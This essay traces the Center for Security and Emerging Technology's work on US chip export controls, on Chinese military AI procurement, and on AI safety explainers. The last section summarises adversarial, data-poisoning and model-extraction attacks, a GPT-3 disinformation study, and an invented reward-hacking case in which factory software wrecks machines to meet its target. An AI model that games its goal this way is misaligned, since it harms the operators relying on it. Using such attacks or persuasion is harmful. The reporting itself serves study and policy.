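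Flynn's example was the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. After export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors, Chinese engineers used a locally designed chip, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost the sale, and the Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars. Flynn dated this to 2016, but Khan later dated the American restrictions on China's supercomputing centres to 2015, which better fits a machine that was already the world's fastest in June 2016. One state-funded supercomputer is also weak evidence about a whole industry. Flynn noted that China might have made the replacement chips with imported equipment, which is why he wanted to control equipment first.

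He therefore advised against broad controls on AI chips "at this time" and favoured controls on specific users and uses. Khan's 2021 CSET paper *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also recommended "maintaining China's advanced chip dependence", alongside policies to promote the industry at home and in allied countries.

Khan worried more than Flynn about the downsides of export controls. Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, got 30% of its revenue from China, and ASML got 15%. He warned that controls could lead toolmakers to move to countries without them, and that China might retaliate. In his first paper, he made no firm recommendation and left the full assessment to later work.

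*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020), published that October, may have been the most practical of these papers for someone drafting a rule. It goes through the existing controls item by item and shows where they had gaps. A company needed a licence to sell China an EUV machine, but not to sell it most etching equipment, which carves circuits into silicon, or process control equipment, which checks for defects. The controls didn't cover GPUs, the most important chips for AI training. BIS had also approved most licence applications for the items that were controlled.

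Khan also described the case of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese maker of memory chips accused of stealing secrets from the American firm Micron. When BIS cut it off from American suppliers in 2018, it had just built a $6 billion factory. Staff from Applied Materials left the same day, and engineers from two other American toolmakers and the Dutch firm ASML soon followed. The company halted operations in 2019. So a chip factory needs its suppliers' engineers as well as their machines, and American rules could in practice stop Dutch firms too.

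### The rule of 7 October 2022

BIS created two new export control categories, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met both of two thresholds. Its processing speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to be at least 4,800. Its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections leave expensive processors idle.

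The October 2022 export controls covered only chips that reached limits on both computing performance and interconnect speed. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI training, reached both. It did 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gave it a performance score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, just over the limit, and its interconnect ran at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated just as fast but had an interconnect of 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could legally sell it to China.

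The rule also covered chips made abroad. A Taiwanese factory that used American equipment to make a listed chip needed an American licence to ship it to China, whoever designed the chip. Separate provisions restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size.

For equipment, BIS looked at what a Chinese factory was making. Suppliers needed a licence to sell to a factory that made any of these:

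- logic chips (processors) at 16 or 14 nm and below, or with the non-flat transistors typical of those generations
- working-memory chips at 18 nm or below
- storage chips with 128 or more layers

American citizens and residents also needed a licence to help such factories, even when the equipment was not American. Several toolmakers withdrew their American engineers within days, much as they had from Fujian Jinhua.

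### How closely the rule followed CSET's advice

| Subject | CSET's papers | The October 2022 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chipmaking machines | Restrict them together with the Netherlands and Japan | Restricted American equipment first; the allies joined in 2023 |
| How advanced | Khan: lithography for 45 nm and below | Equipment for logic factories at 16/14 nm and below |
| AI chips | Flynn: only for particular users and uses, until equipment controls are in place | All buyers in China, above a performance limit |
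| General-purpose AI software | No new controls | No new controls |
| Engineers' help | Khan described its effect on Fujian Jinhua | Licence required for Americans |

CSET's research matches the controls most closely on equipment, including on what to do if the allies hesitated. Khan wanted the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to act together, but he wrote in an endnote to his 2019 paper that if the Netherlands would not take part, the United States and Japan could restrict other tools, such as those for deposition (adding thin layers of material), etching and process control. In October 2022 the American government did roughly that, but without Japan. It then persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to join, which they agreed to do in January 2023. Their own rules came into force that summer and autumn.

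The limit for logic chips is 16 nm, the same figure CSET used to define state-of-the-art chips. The match doesn't necessarily show borrowing, because manufacturers changed the shape of their transistors at that point and any engineer might have drawn the line there. The much more distinctive limits of 4,800 and 600 don't appear in the recommendations in CSET's papers. They closely fit a particular Nvidia product that came out after most of those papers.

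The rule departed from the advice on AI chips. Flynn could have accepted broad chip controls once equipment controls had taken effect, but BIS imposed both on the same day. China kept the machines it had already bought, and every Chinese AI company now had a reason to buy domestic chips. A defender of the rule could reasonably answer that waiting several years would have let China buy enough A100s to make the delay pointless. But accepting that argument means abandoning the goal of keeping China dependent on foreign chips.

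### Former CSET staff in the White House

Four people from CSET went to work in the government that made the rule. Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House starting in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, a former CSET fellow, ran the technology directorate of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. Khan, who had written most of the chip papers, joined the council's staff. Buchanan also moved to the White House and later became its special adviser on AI.

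Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, has recalled being approached about restricting China's access to chips, which suggests that the idea did not start in his bureau. His recollection is useful because he had no stake in CSET's reputation, but we can't tell from it who chose the limits or whether anyone consulted a CSET report at the time.

Matheny had already left for RAND when BIS published the rule, and the others worked for the president, who could have rejected their advice. They may also have changed their minds. Khan's papers favoured keeping China dependent on foreign chips, yet the administration he served cut China off from the best ones. This makes it hard to describe the rule as CSET's policy. Much more plausibly, CSET gave the White House an official who had spent years, some of them funded by Open Philanthropy, learning which machines mattered and which gaps BIS had left open.

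### Other reasons Washington acted

American officials were restricting China's access to chipmaking machines before CSET had published anything on the subject. They acted against Fujian Jinhua in 2018, the year before CSET opened, and the Trump administration was already pressing the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending an EUV machine to China. The administration restricted sales to Huawei in 2019. In 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that factories anywhere in the world made for Huawei with American equipment, and the October 2022 rule applied the same legal method to far more buyers. The government therefore had the idea and the legal tools without CSET's help.

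The National Security Commission on AI recommended in March 2021 that the United States try to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. It also wanted the Dutch and Japanese governments to help withhold advanced lithography machines from China. Its report had far more political weight than an issue brief from a new centre at Georgetown. But the commission was not fully independent of CSET, since Matheny was one of its members.

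BIS justified the rule mainly by China's military modernisation, including the use of supercomputers to design weapons and of AI to speed up military decisions. CSET had published evidence on Chinese military chip purchases that June, but the Pentagon had been worried for much longer. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". That goal explains the break with CSET's advice better than anything in its papers. Selling a rival good chips while withholding the best chipmaking machines makes sense if the aim is to keep it dependent, but there is no reason to sell the chips if the aim is the largest possible lead.

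Without CSET, the United States would probably still have tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. CSET probably made the controls more precise and tied them more firmly to AI, and it may have brought them forward. No public document shows how large these effects were.

### Whether the controls worked

Nvidia adapted quickly, with slightly weaker chips such as the A800. BIS concluded that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2025). In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect limit and instead required a licence for any data-centre chip whose computing performance scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if that performance was packed into a small enough area. The second test stopped companies from splitting a powerful chip into several smaller ones. Nvidia then designed another chip for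 China, the H20, to fit the new limits. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's special chips for China made up around 15% of sales while they were legal, from late 2022 to October 2023 and again from about February 2024 to April 2025.

In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 too, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion loss. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) supports keeping advanced chips from China's military but thought this restriction went too far. It argues that chip companies fund each new generation from worldwide sales, so losing the Chinese market slows American firms, while Chinese buyers turn to Huawei. This resembles Flynn's account of TaihuLight, on a much larger scale. CSIS adds that China's AI industry remains competitive with America's despite the efforts of successive administrations.

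However, China wanted its own chip industry long before the rule. Khan described the subsidies and the "Made in China 2025" plan in 2020, so the critics can't blame the controls for all of Huawei's progress. The good models built by Chinese companies don't show that the controls failed either, because the companies could buy nearly equivalent chips for the first year and might have built better models with more of them.

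The figures on Chinese chips give each side something. Chinese AI chips were about ten times slower than the best Western ones in 2018 and only about three times slower by the time of Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which compares Huawei's Ascend 910C with Nvidia's B200. The gap narrowed even as Washington tightened the controls. But Chinese manufacturers have made AI chips in smaller quantities. Suppose a country's chips are a third as fast and it has a fifth as many of them. It then has a fifteenth of the computing power, although a comparison of single chips would suggest a third. The controls on machines mainly affect quantity, so that is where to look for their effect, and it is much harder to measure than the speed of a chip. (Open Philanthropy has funded Epoch AI, so it is not a wholly independent judge of a policy associated with CSET.)

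Enforcement is a weaker point. The controls work only if BIS can tell who ends up with a chip, detect shipments through third countries, and stop buyers from combining many weaker chips or renting computing power abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. CSET's early papers covered enforcement less because they concentrated on machines that weigh many tonnes and number in the dozens, rather than on GPUs, which fit in a suitcase.

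Khan's forecast about lithography, which runs to 2029, has held so far but looks less secure than it did in 2019. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm chip that a Chinese factory had made on older imported immersion machines. Khan had wanted to restrict those machines as well, but the allied controls came too late to stop China from buying many of them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

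The controls of October 2022 still provide the framework in 2026, but Washington has become more willing to allow chip sales to China. These controls are separate from the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world before the Trump administration rescinded it that May. The administration later reversed its position on the H20. In December 2025 it announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case. The H200 exceeds the existing limits on processing performance almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank with money from Open Philanthropy. The controls on chipmaking machines remain. Selling China good chips while withholding the machines to make them is closer to what Flynn and Khan recommended in 2020 than the 2022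 rule was, though Flynn would have wanted much more control over who received the chips.

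## CSET's translations and monitoring of Chinese AI

CSET's advice on chips depended on knowing what China could make and what its armed forces wanted to buy. Much of the evidence was public but in Chinese, which few American policymakers could read. From its first year, CSET therefore translated Chinese documents and turned Chinese public records into data. Governments usually leave this work to intelligence services, but CSET did it itself and published the results.

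Most of the people who built this operation had done similar work in government. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been a senior CIA officer and had monitored Asian-language publications for the agency's Open Source Enterprise, which collects unclassified information (CSET's *William Hannas*). Ben Murphy, the translation manager, had spent 14 years at the agency as a linguist, analyst and editor (CSET's *Ben Murphy*). Dewey Murdick set up the data team before he became director.

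### Choosing and translating documents

Many of the documents CSET translated are official plans, rules and notices. They include the science ministry's 2019 guidelines for cities seeking to become AI pilot zones, and a 2011 recruitment notice for the Thousand Talents Program, which brings scientists to China from abroad. CSET also translated the membership list of a ministry group of AI experts and added notes on each member from public sources, without which the list would have been of little use to American officials.

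Other translations show where Chinese sources saw weaknesses. In 2018 the state-run newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* ran a series on 35 technologies that China had to import. CSET published the series in English as *Chokepoints* in May 2022, five months before the American chip controls. The list of vulnerabilities was four years old by then, but its Chinese origin makes it hard to dismiss as American guesswork.

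According to its request form, CSET also translates documents free of charge for American government agencies, universities and non-profits, though it may decline a request, put other work first or limit who sees the result. A request from an agency would count as the second kind of uptake, asking for advice, but a published translation does not necessarily show who requested it.

The choice of which documents to translate matters because English readers can mistake one Chinese officer's essay for national policy. CSIS runs a similar project, Interpret: China, whose selection criteria include whether a document represents the official line or makes a new argument that might influence policy.

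Murphy started a glossary in 2019 to keep the translations consistent, and it now has more than 15,000 terms. Some entries involve political judgment. For example, he uses "Central Propaganda Department" rather than the official English name, "Central Publicity Department", because he considers the official name misleading. The glossary's *Documentation*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, warns that many translations are tentative and that Murphy, who has the final say on all of them, is not an expert in most of the technical fields. CSET did not make the glossary public until December 2024, so in 2023 outsiders benefited from it only through the translations.

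### Turning public records into data

Murdick's team collected several kinds of record in very large numbers, used software to pick out those about AI, and counted them. For research papers, ETO merges five platforms into a collection that now covers over 280 million articles. Software trained on papers with known subjects labels the rest. According to ETO, a second program sorts papers into about 91,000 clusters, using their citations and the similarity of their titles and abstracts. An analyst can then see which countries publish most in a narrow area, such as recognising faces in poor light, without guessing the right search terms. ETO handles patents in much the same way, with the help of the patent offices' subject codes.

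CSET worked with the British company AMPLYFI to analyze 6.8 million Chinese job advertisements. CSET's *China's AI Workforce* explains that AMPLYFI sorted them into AI and non-AI jobs using categories CSET had already applied to the American workforce, so that the two countries were easier to compare. In advertisements from spring 2021, more than three-quarters of the AI jobs were around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Pearl River Delta. The advertisements show only that employers wanted workers, and some of the jobs may never have been filled.

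The Emerging Technology Observatory opened some of this data to the public in late 2022. *Introducing the Emerging Technology Observatory* names the Musk Foundation and Open Philanthropy as funders and presents a map of world research, a tracker of AI activity by country, and a guide to the chip supply chain. Staff demonstrated these three tools at an online event on 5 December, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A fourth tool, Scout, which summarises Chinese technology news in English, followed only in September 2023.

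The research map leaves out papers available only in China-based journals, as ETO warns its users, so it probably understates Chinese work in fields where Chinese researchers publish mainly in China.

### What the Chinese military was buying

The best-known product of this work is *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a study of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It uses purchasing notices, narrowed down in stages, that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020.

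| Stage | Records |
| --- | --- |
| All notices | 66,207 |
| Notices announcing that a supplier had won an equipment contract | 21,086 |
| Those that were public and gave details | 18,354 |
| Those with one of 14 keywords in the name, such as "intelligent" or "unmanned" | 523 |
| Those the authors judged to concern AI after reading them | 343 |

About 1.9% of the public contracts concerned AI. The largest group, 121 contracts, was for intelligent and autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. Another 63 were for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information and electronic warfare. Most of the 273 suppliers were private companies founded after 2010, and only 8% of the suppliers were listed under American export controls or sanctions. This was probably the most useful finding for officials, because it meant that blacklisting the big state arms makers would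 miss most of the trade.

The authors sorted the contracts by hand and checked their labels with Elicit, a research assistant that the non-profit research lab Ought had built on language models. Elicit learned from some of the authors' labels and then labelled the other contracts. Its labels matched theirs in 50% of cases, and in 62% after one of the authors had reviewed the disagreements and recoded some of the data. Agreement was low even then, and part of the improvement may have come from the authors changing their own labels. The low agreement casts most doubt on the breakdown by use, which the authors acknowledged was subjective. Their conclusion also contradicts their count by giving information operations and the electromagnetic spectrum as the most common purpose of the contracts, when the vehicle group was four times as large.

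Journalists and officials were likely to remember the spending estimate of at least $1.6 billion a year. Only 205 of the contracts listed a price, and at an average of $240,000 these total about $49 million over eight months. The $1.6 billion is an extrapolation, calculated as 1.9% of the roughly $86 billion that China spent on military equipment, which was about 41% of its official defence budget of $209 billion.

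Fedasiuk and his colleagues called this a floor because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But 1.9% is AI's share of the number of contracts, and its share of the money could be higher or lower. They also counted off-the-shelf drones as AI. Without the vehicle group, 222 contracts remain, or 1.2% of the total, and the same calculation gives about $1 billion. Excluding the whole group is too strict, since some of the vehicles were autonomous, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the definition of AI.

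The definition also affects the study's comparison with the United States. CSET put Chinese spending at $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion, taking the top of the range from its earlier estimate for military AI research, and judged it roughly equal to American spending. By the estimates CSET cited, the Pentagon spent $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion on AI and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. Since the Chinese contracts include drones, it is fairer to compare them with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion, which suggests that the Pentagon was spending more. Yet in its summary of the South China Morning Post's coverage of the study, CSET wrote that the Chinese military "could be investing more" than the United States.

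Published tenders leave out information that careful coding cannot recover. About a quarter of the notices were confidential or secret, and the public ones give few technical specifications. A contract award doesn't show that the supplier delivered the goods or that they worked. Sellers also often label products "intelligent", and the authors could not tell whether many of the "intelligent" vehicles used machine learning.

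### Which chips it bought

In June 2022 CSET published *Silicon Twist*, a second study based on the same 66,000 records. It identifies 24 public contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. The American companies Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi designed nearly all of them. CSET found no public order for a high-end Chinese-designed AI chip.

None of the seven vendors was on an American control list, and probably none of the 97 chips needed an export licence from any government. The military bought chips through intermediaries and finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which could buy American chips freely. This is strong evidence that controls on particular users were failing, and it counts against Flynn's 2020 advice to rely on them for the time being.

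But 97 chips is a small number compared with the thousands needed to train a large model. The purchases show that the military could get American chips, but not that it was building anything large with them. The absence of Chinese chips from these purchases is even weaker evidence, because the military might order those through secret tenders. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) misreported the 97 chips as 97 "public records" of purchases, which made the evidence sound about four times as broad as it was.

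CSET's recommendations were cautious. It proposed that controls be based on a chip's technical features and agreed with allies, and that the United States collect more Chinese public documents. It opposed a general embargo on chips for China because that would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. CSET wrote that the larger questions involved "too many unknown variables to answer confidently". The October 2022 rule did use technical features, but the government issued it without first getting allies to agree.

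### Jeffrey Ding's less alarming picture

Jeffrey Ding read many of the same kinds of sources and was usually less impressed. He was a doctoral student at Oxford when the Future of Humanity Institute published his *Deciphering China's AI Dream* in 2018. The year before, the Chinese government had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many Americans took the plan as a sign that China was already close. Ding built an index from measures of hardware, data, research and commercial activity, on which China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in access to data. An average of such different measures is only a rough guide, but it was a useful check on people who had inferred China's abilities from its ambitions. Ding also stressed that companies and local governments pursued their own interests and did not simply carry out Beijing's plan.

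His newsletter, ChinAI, publishes what Ding (2026) calls "(sometimes) weekly translations of Chinese-language musings on AI". It is free to read, though readers who can afford to may pay. His choice of texts probably explains part of the difference between his views and the alarm in Washington. A ministry's plan describes what the ministry hopes for, while engineers and journalists also write about shortages, bad data and products that nobody uses.

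Ding was also a non-resident fellow at CSET, so his disagreement with the more alarming readings was partly within the same small group. John Lee came to a similar view of the military in 2023, reporting in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones thought the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI.

### What was ready for 2023

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. DigiChina, a project then based at Stanford, had an English translation online the next day, and CSET's Helen Toner was one of the translators. DigiChina had been translating Chinese technology laws for years, and its editor, Graham Webster, described it to Tech Policy Press as a network of people from different institutions. The translation let Americans see that China was preparing to regulate chatbots quite strictly. The draft required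 companies to ensure that their training data was accurate, while the final rules, issued that July, only required them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

American companies often argued that regulation would let China overtake them, so officials needed to know how good Chinese language models were. In April 2023 GovAI published a review by Ding and Jenny Xiao of 26 large Chinese models. In June Ding, Xiao and Toner argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that fear of China was a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated. Congress was asking about this, and all three had studied the subject before it became popular. Chinese companies have since released much stronger models, so the argument would need new evidence today.

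Ding told the Senate Intelligence Committee that September that China was much worse at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. A month later Hannas told members of the House that American efforts to follow foreign science were "frankly pathetic", as The Washington Times (2023) reported. He and his colleague Huey-Meei Chang had estimated that China had 100,000 analysts following foreign science, mostly American.

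The first proposal in CSET's *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (2019) was that the American government collect and analyse more data of this kind, and *Silicon Twist* repeated the advice in 2022. Hannas's testimony in October 2023 suggests that the government had still not followed it. He had an interest in saying so, because he was asking Congress to value his own specialism, but it would be an odd complaint if the government had adopted CSET's main recommendation.

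### Did the reports lead Beijing to close its databases?

In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that CSET and CNAS had helped provoke new Chinese limits on foreign access to data. Its unnamed sources said that think tank research on subjects such as cooperation between the military and private organisations had alarmed senior officials. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* and Taipei Times (2023) only repeated the Journal's report, so the coverage amounts to one source.

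The claim is plausible. *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) listed the topics involved as cooperation between the military and industry, the PLA's chip purchases and the Thousand Talents Program. CSET had published on all three. The timing also fits, since the limits followed both procurement studies.

But the limits covered far more than the material CSET had used to embarrass the PLA. investingLive, summarising an earlier Journal report, listed company registrations, patents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks as well as procurement documents. Foreign customers were also losing access to Wind, a Shanghai company that sells economic and financial data to investors. A study of army contracts is a poor explanation for cutting off foreign investors' access to economic data.

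Beijing had broader reasons to restrict foreign access to Chinese data. It was tightening its rules on sending data abroad and had just widened its anti-espionage law. Chinese regulators had also opened a security review of CNKI, the country's main database of academic papers, in June 2022. CSET's access to CNKI changed in March 2023, but CSET spokeswoman Lynne Weil said in CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* that many other organisations and university libraries had received the same notice, so CSET does not seem to have been singled out. One researcher said in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) that conditions for research inside China had been worsening since before the pandemic.

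The reports most likely gave another argument to officials who already wanted tighter control, and may have hastened the limits on procurement records in particular. CNKI and Wind would probably have become harder to use even without CSET.

The limits damaged the work. ETO says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data difficult to get, and its collection contains relatively little of it. But CSET's researchers were still analysing tenders in 2026, and CSET had put the raw contract data from *Harnessed Lightning* online, so Beijing could not withdraw it. Unlike an intelligence agency, CSET could not keep quiet about its sources and still inform the public, so using them always carried some risk of losing them.

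### Did the research feed a race?

CSET's main funder had worried about officials who thought only about staying ahead. A critic could fairly ask whether two CSET studies of Chinese military AI, with a headline about spending equal to America's, created more such officials. Readers remember the $1.6 billion figure more easily than the warning that it is an extrapolation, and a report on what a rival is buying usually pushes its readers to buy more themselves.

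The institutes replied that ignorance is more dangerous. When China limited its data, Scharre (2023) argued in *Statement from CNAS Vice President Paul Scharre on Chinese Data Restriction* that transparency is essential to managing competition between the United States and China. CSET's authors defended their research in Time as "accurate, balanced, and responsible". The institutes' argument has some merit, since military planners who know little about a rival tend to assume the worst, and Ding's work shows that reading Chinese sources can make China look weaker.

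However, the reply defends having information, not an institute's choice of which information to look for. An institute could publish only accurate reports and still cause alarm if all of them were about weapons. CSET did better by also publishing *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, about the obstacles the PLA faces. Its researcher Sam Bresnick urged Americans to "right-size the threat" and, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, pointed to doubts about whether the PLA had enough skilled staff.

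Bresnick has also used military tenders to argue for keeping chips from China. In December 2025, he and Cole McFaul opposed any relaxation of the chip export controls in an opinion piece for The Hill. Their paper *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* again drew on the PLA's purchasing documents in April 2026, as a House committee prepared to discuss bills to tighten the controls. In 2022, CSET researchers had used the same kind of evidence to warn against going too far in restricting chips.

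## Explaining AI accidents, security and misuse to officials before 2023

CSET wrote for officials about AI itself as well as about China. From 2020 its staff published plain-language guides to how AI systems fail, how attackers fool them and how people could misuse them. Most of the guides cover specialised systems, such as software that runs a power station or steers a car. The main exception is a 2021 study of whether GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, could write disinformation.

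### Harm that nobody intended

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a series of short briefs from CSET, explained why AI is harder to trust than older technology. Engineers can show that an aircraft's controls are extremely unlikely to fail, but nobody can yet do the same for machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The series' opening overview sorts the resulting problems into robustness, specification and assurance.

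An AI accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers and users did not intend. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) used the same categories and illustrated them with twelve invented stories, most of them based on real incidents.

Robustness is a system's ability to work correctly on unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. In one story, millions of Americans download an app that detects skin cancer from a photograph. Its developer trained and tested it mainly on data from northern Europe, so it misses many cancers on dark skin, and hundreds of people die before anyone notices the pattern. In another story, a missile defence system mistakes glare over the Bering Strait for a launch and fires interceptors, which Chinese commanders take for an attack.

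Specification means telling the system what its designers want. This is fairly easy if the task is to pick out the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light, an example CSET used, and much harder if the task is to run a business. Arnold and Toner imagined a power company whose software maximises profit during a heat wave. The software keeps changing the output of the turbines to follow prices until dozens of them break, because its instructions don't account for wear and tear. They also described "reward hacking", in which a system meets its stated target in a way that defeats the purpose. In their example, software at a chip factory has the goal of minimising unplanned stoppages on the packaging line. It meets this goal by wrecking the machines that make the chips, so that the line has nothing to package and never starts.

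Assurance means that people can monitor a system, understand it and step in. Rudner and Toner presented interpretability, the ability to see why a system did what it did, as a way to provide assurance. Arnold and Toner's story of an ambulance service shows why interpretability would help. Software that has worked well for two months suddenly sends patients from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens. The dispatchers notice but do nothing, because the software's odd decisions have always turned out to be right before.

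Arnold and Toner credited these categories to DeepMind's safety team. CSET's contribution was to explain them to people who did not read machine learning papers. An official who talked about robustness and assurance in 2023 might therefore have learned the words from CSET, from DeepMind or from computer scientists elsewhere.

Arnold and Toner thought accidents were more likely where competitors are rushing, where a system is complex or too fast for people to intervene, and where users have little training. They also worried about a single model running in many places, because the same error would then occur in all of them.

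They asked the American government to do four things:

- collect reports of AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation
- pay for more research on AI safety, which received almost none of the billions spent on AI
- develop standards and ways to test AI systems
- work with other countries, possibly including China, to reduce the risk of accidents

The testing proposal was the most fully worked out. Congress would fund a National AI Testbed, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would build it. Public and private developers could test their systems there on standard data under standard conditions. The proposal on accident reports was less complete. Arnold and Toner suggested that the government could offer companies confidentiality or require some disclosures,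 but they did not define which accidents a company would have to report.

CSET also tried to find out who was working on these problems. Its *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (February 2022) covers research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, the study of how a system can learn what people want.

### Attacks on AI systems

An AI system can misread its surroundings by accident or because an opponent deceives it. Lohn (2020) demonstrated such deception in *Hacking AI* with a photograph of Healy Hall at Georgetown University. An ordinary image-recognition program reasonably identified the building as a castle, with 85.8% confidence. After Lohn made changes to the image that a person would struggle to notice, the program identified it as a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

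Attackers can also corrupt the data a system learns from, so that it picks up a pattern they have chosen. Others try to extract secrets from a system by studying its answers. With enough answers, they can build a close copy of the system or work out whether a particular person's medical records were in its training data. Several of these attacks require no access to the victim's computers.

Software companies usually fix a security hole with a patch. Lohn explained that this often does not work for machine learning, and he thought defenders were losing. He therefore advised officials to protect the larger system around the model. For example, if an attacker makes a car's camera misread a stop sign, the car may still stop because its radar detects crossing traffic. He wanted officials to weigh the risk of each sensitive use of machine learning rather than ban them all.

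*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) covers the risks of sharing AI resources. Developers save a lot of time by building on code, models and data that other people have published, but they also inherit any weakness somebody has hidden there. This was one of the more far-sighted subjects in the set, because after 2022 thousands of companies built products on a handful of language models.

CSET continued this work by bringing specialists together for a workshop on AI security in July 2022, before the rush for advice began. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), the resulting report, came out the following April, after the rush had begun.

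### Whether GPT-3 could write disinformation

OpenAI had not released GPT-3 to the public when CSET began its study, but it gave the researchers free access. Ben Buchanan, Andrew Lohn, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova spent about half a year with the model, according to The Next Web (2021), and published CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. They compared GPT-3 with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that employed hundreds of people to stir up American voters online in 2016. To find out how much of that work a machine could do, they gave GPT-3 six tasks.

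| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human help |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | A news article rewritten with a new slant | Reasonable, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement | Easily copied the style; effect on followers unknown |
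| Wedging | Messages aimed at racial, religious or other groups to divide them | Credible within minutes, with human help |
| Persuasion | Arguments meant to change people's views on two foreign policy questions | Changed some survey respondents' positions |

GPT-3 did best with short texts. At Black Hat, a security conference, the researchers showed what it could do with five conspiracy tweets about the presidential election, a few hashtags and the names of some states. It produced more tweets in the same style and mentioned Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton who did not appear in the prompt (Infosecurity Magazine, 2021).

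GPT-3 did worse with longer texts. It tended to drift off the subject, and readers found its rewritten news stories less authentic than the originals. The researchers also had it write articles in the style of three newspapers, then used a program they had built to guess which paper each article came from. According to an interview with Lohn that CSET reposted, the program matched only 52% of the New York Times imitations to that paper. Random guessing would have matched 33%, so GPT-3 had picked up some of the style, but not much. An older model, GPT-2, did considerably better after extra training on the right kind of article.

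The persuasion test attracted the most attention. GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China. The researchers chose the best ones and showed them to Americans in a survey. The share of people who opposed the sanctions doubled after they read five messages against them.

*AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input* (Dunhill, 2021) reported that a sample of 1,171 people found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, or 70% when the statements fitted their own politics. On one question, GPT-3's messages made people 54% more likely to agree with the position it argued for. This is a relative increase, so if 40 people in 100 held the view without the messages, about 62 would hold it with them. Dunhill wrongly described GPT-3 as open-source, so his numbers deserve some caution, and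 Infosecurity Magazine put the survey at around 1,700 people. The researchers may have dropped some respondents before the analysis, which would explain the difference.

The survey shows that a few machine-written sentences can persuade people, at least long enough to answer a question, but not that the machine was any better at this than a person. Lohn and Musser told SC Media that they could not yet say whether GPT-3 was as convincing as a human writer, or whether any tweet containing any argument would have had the same effect. The messages also concerned subjects on which most Americans had no strong party loyalty. A later experiment partly addressed the comparison with human writers by testing GPT-3's articles against six real propaganda articles on the same subjects. Stanford HAI (2024) reports that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals, but officials had already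 had to form a view by then.

CSET concluded that GPT-3 would not replace all the people in a disinformation campaign but would let them write far more. The researchers regarded their results as a low estimate, since a hostile government would have more money and fewer scruples. Some press coverage was less careful. The Next Web objected that GPT-3 could not dupe anyone by itself. That was a fair reply to the headlines but not to the study, whose main finding was about people and the model working together. Global Government Forum's *AI could scale up disinformation campaigns, researchers warn* (2021) reported to its civil service readership that GPT-3 with a skilled operator had fooled 88% of readers. That figure probably comes from OpenAI's 2020 paper, where it describes only the most convincing news story.

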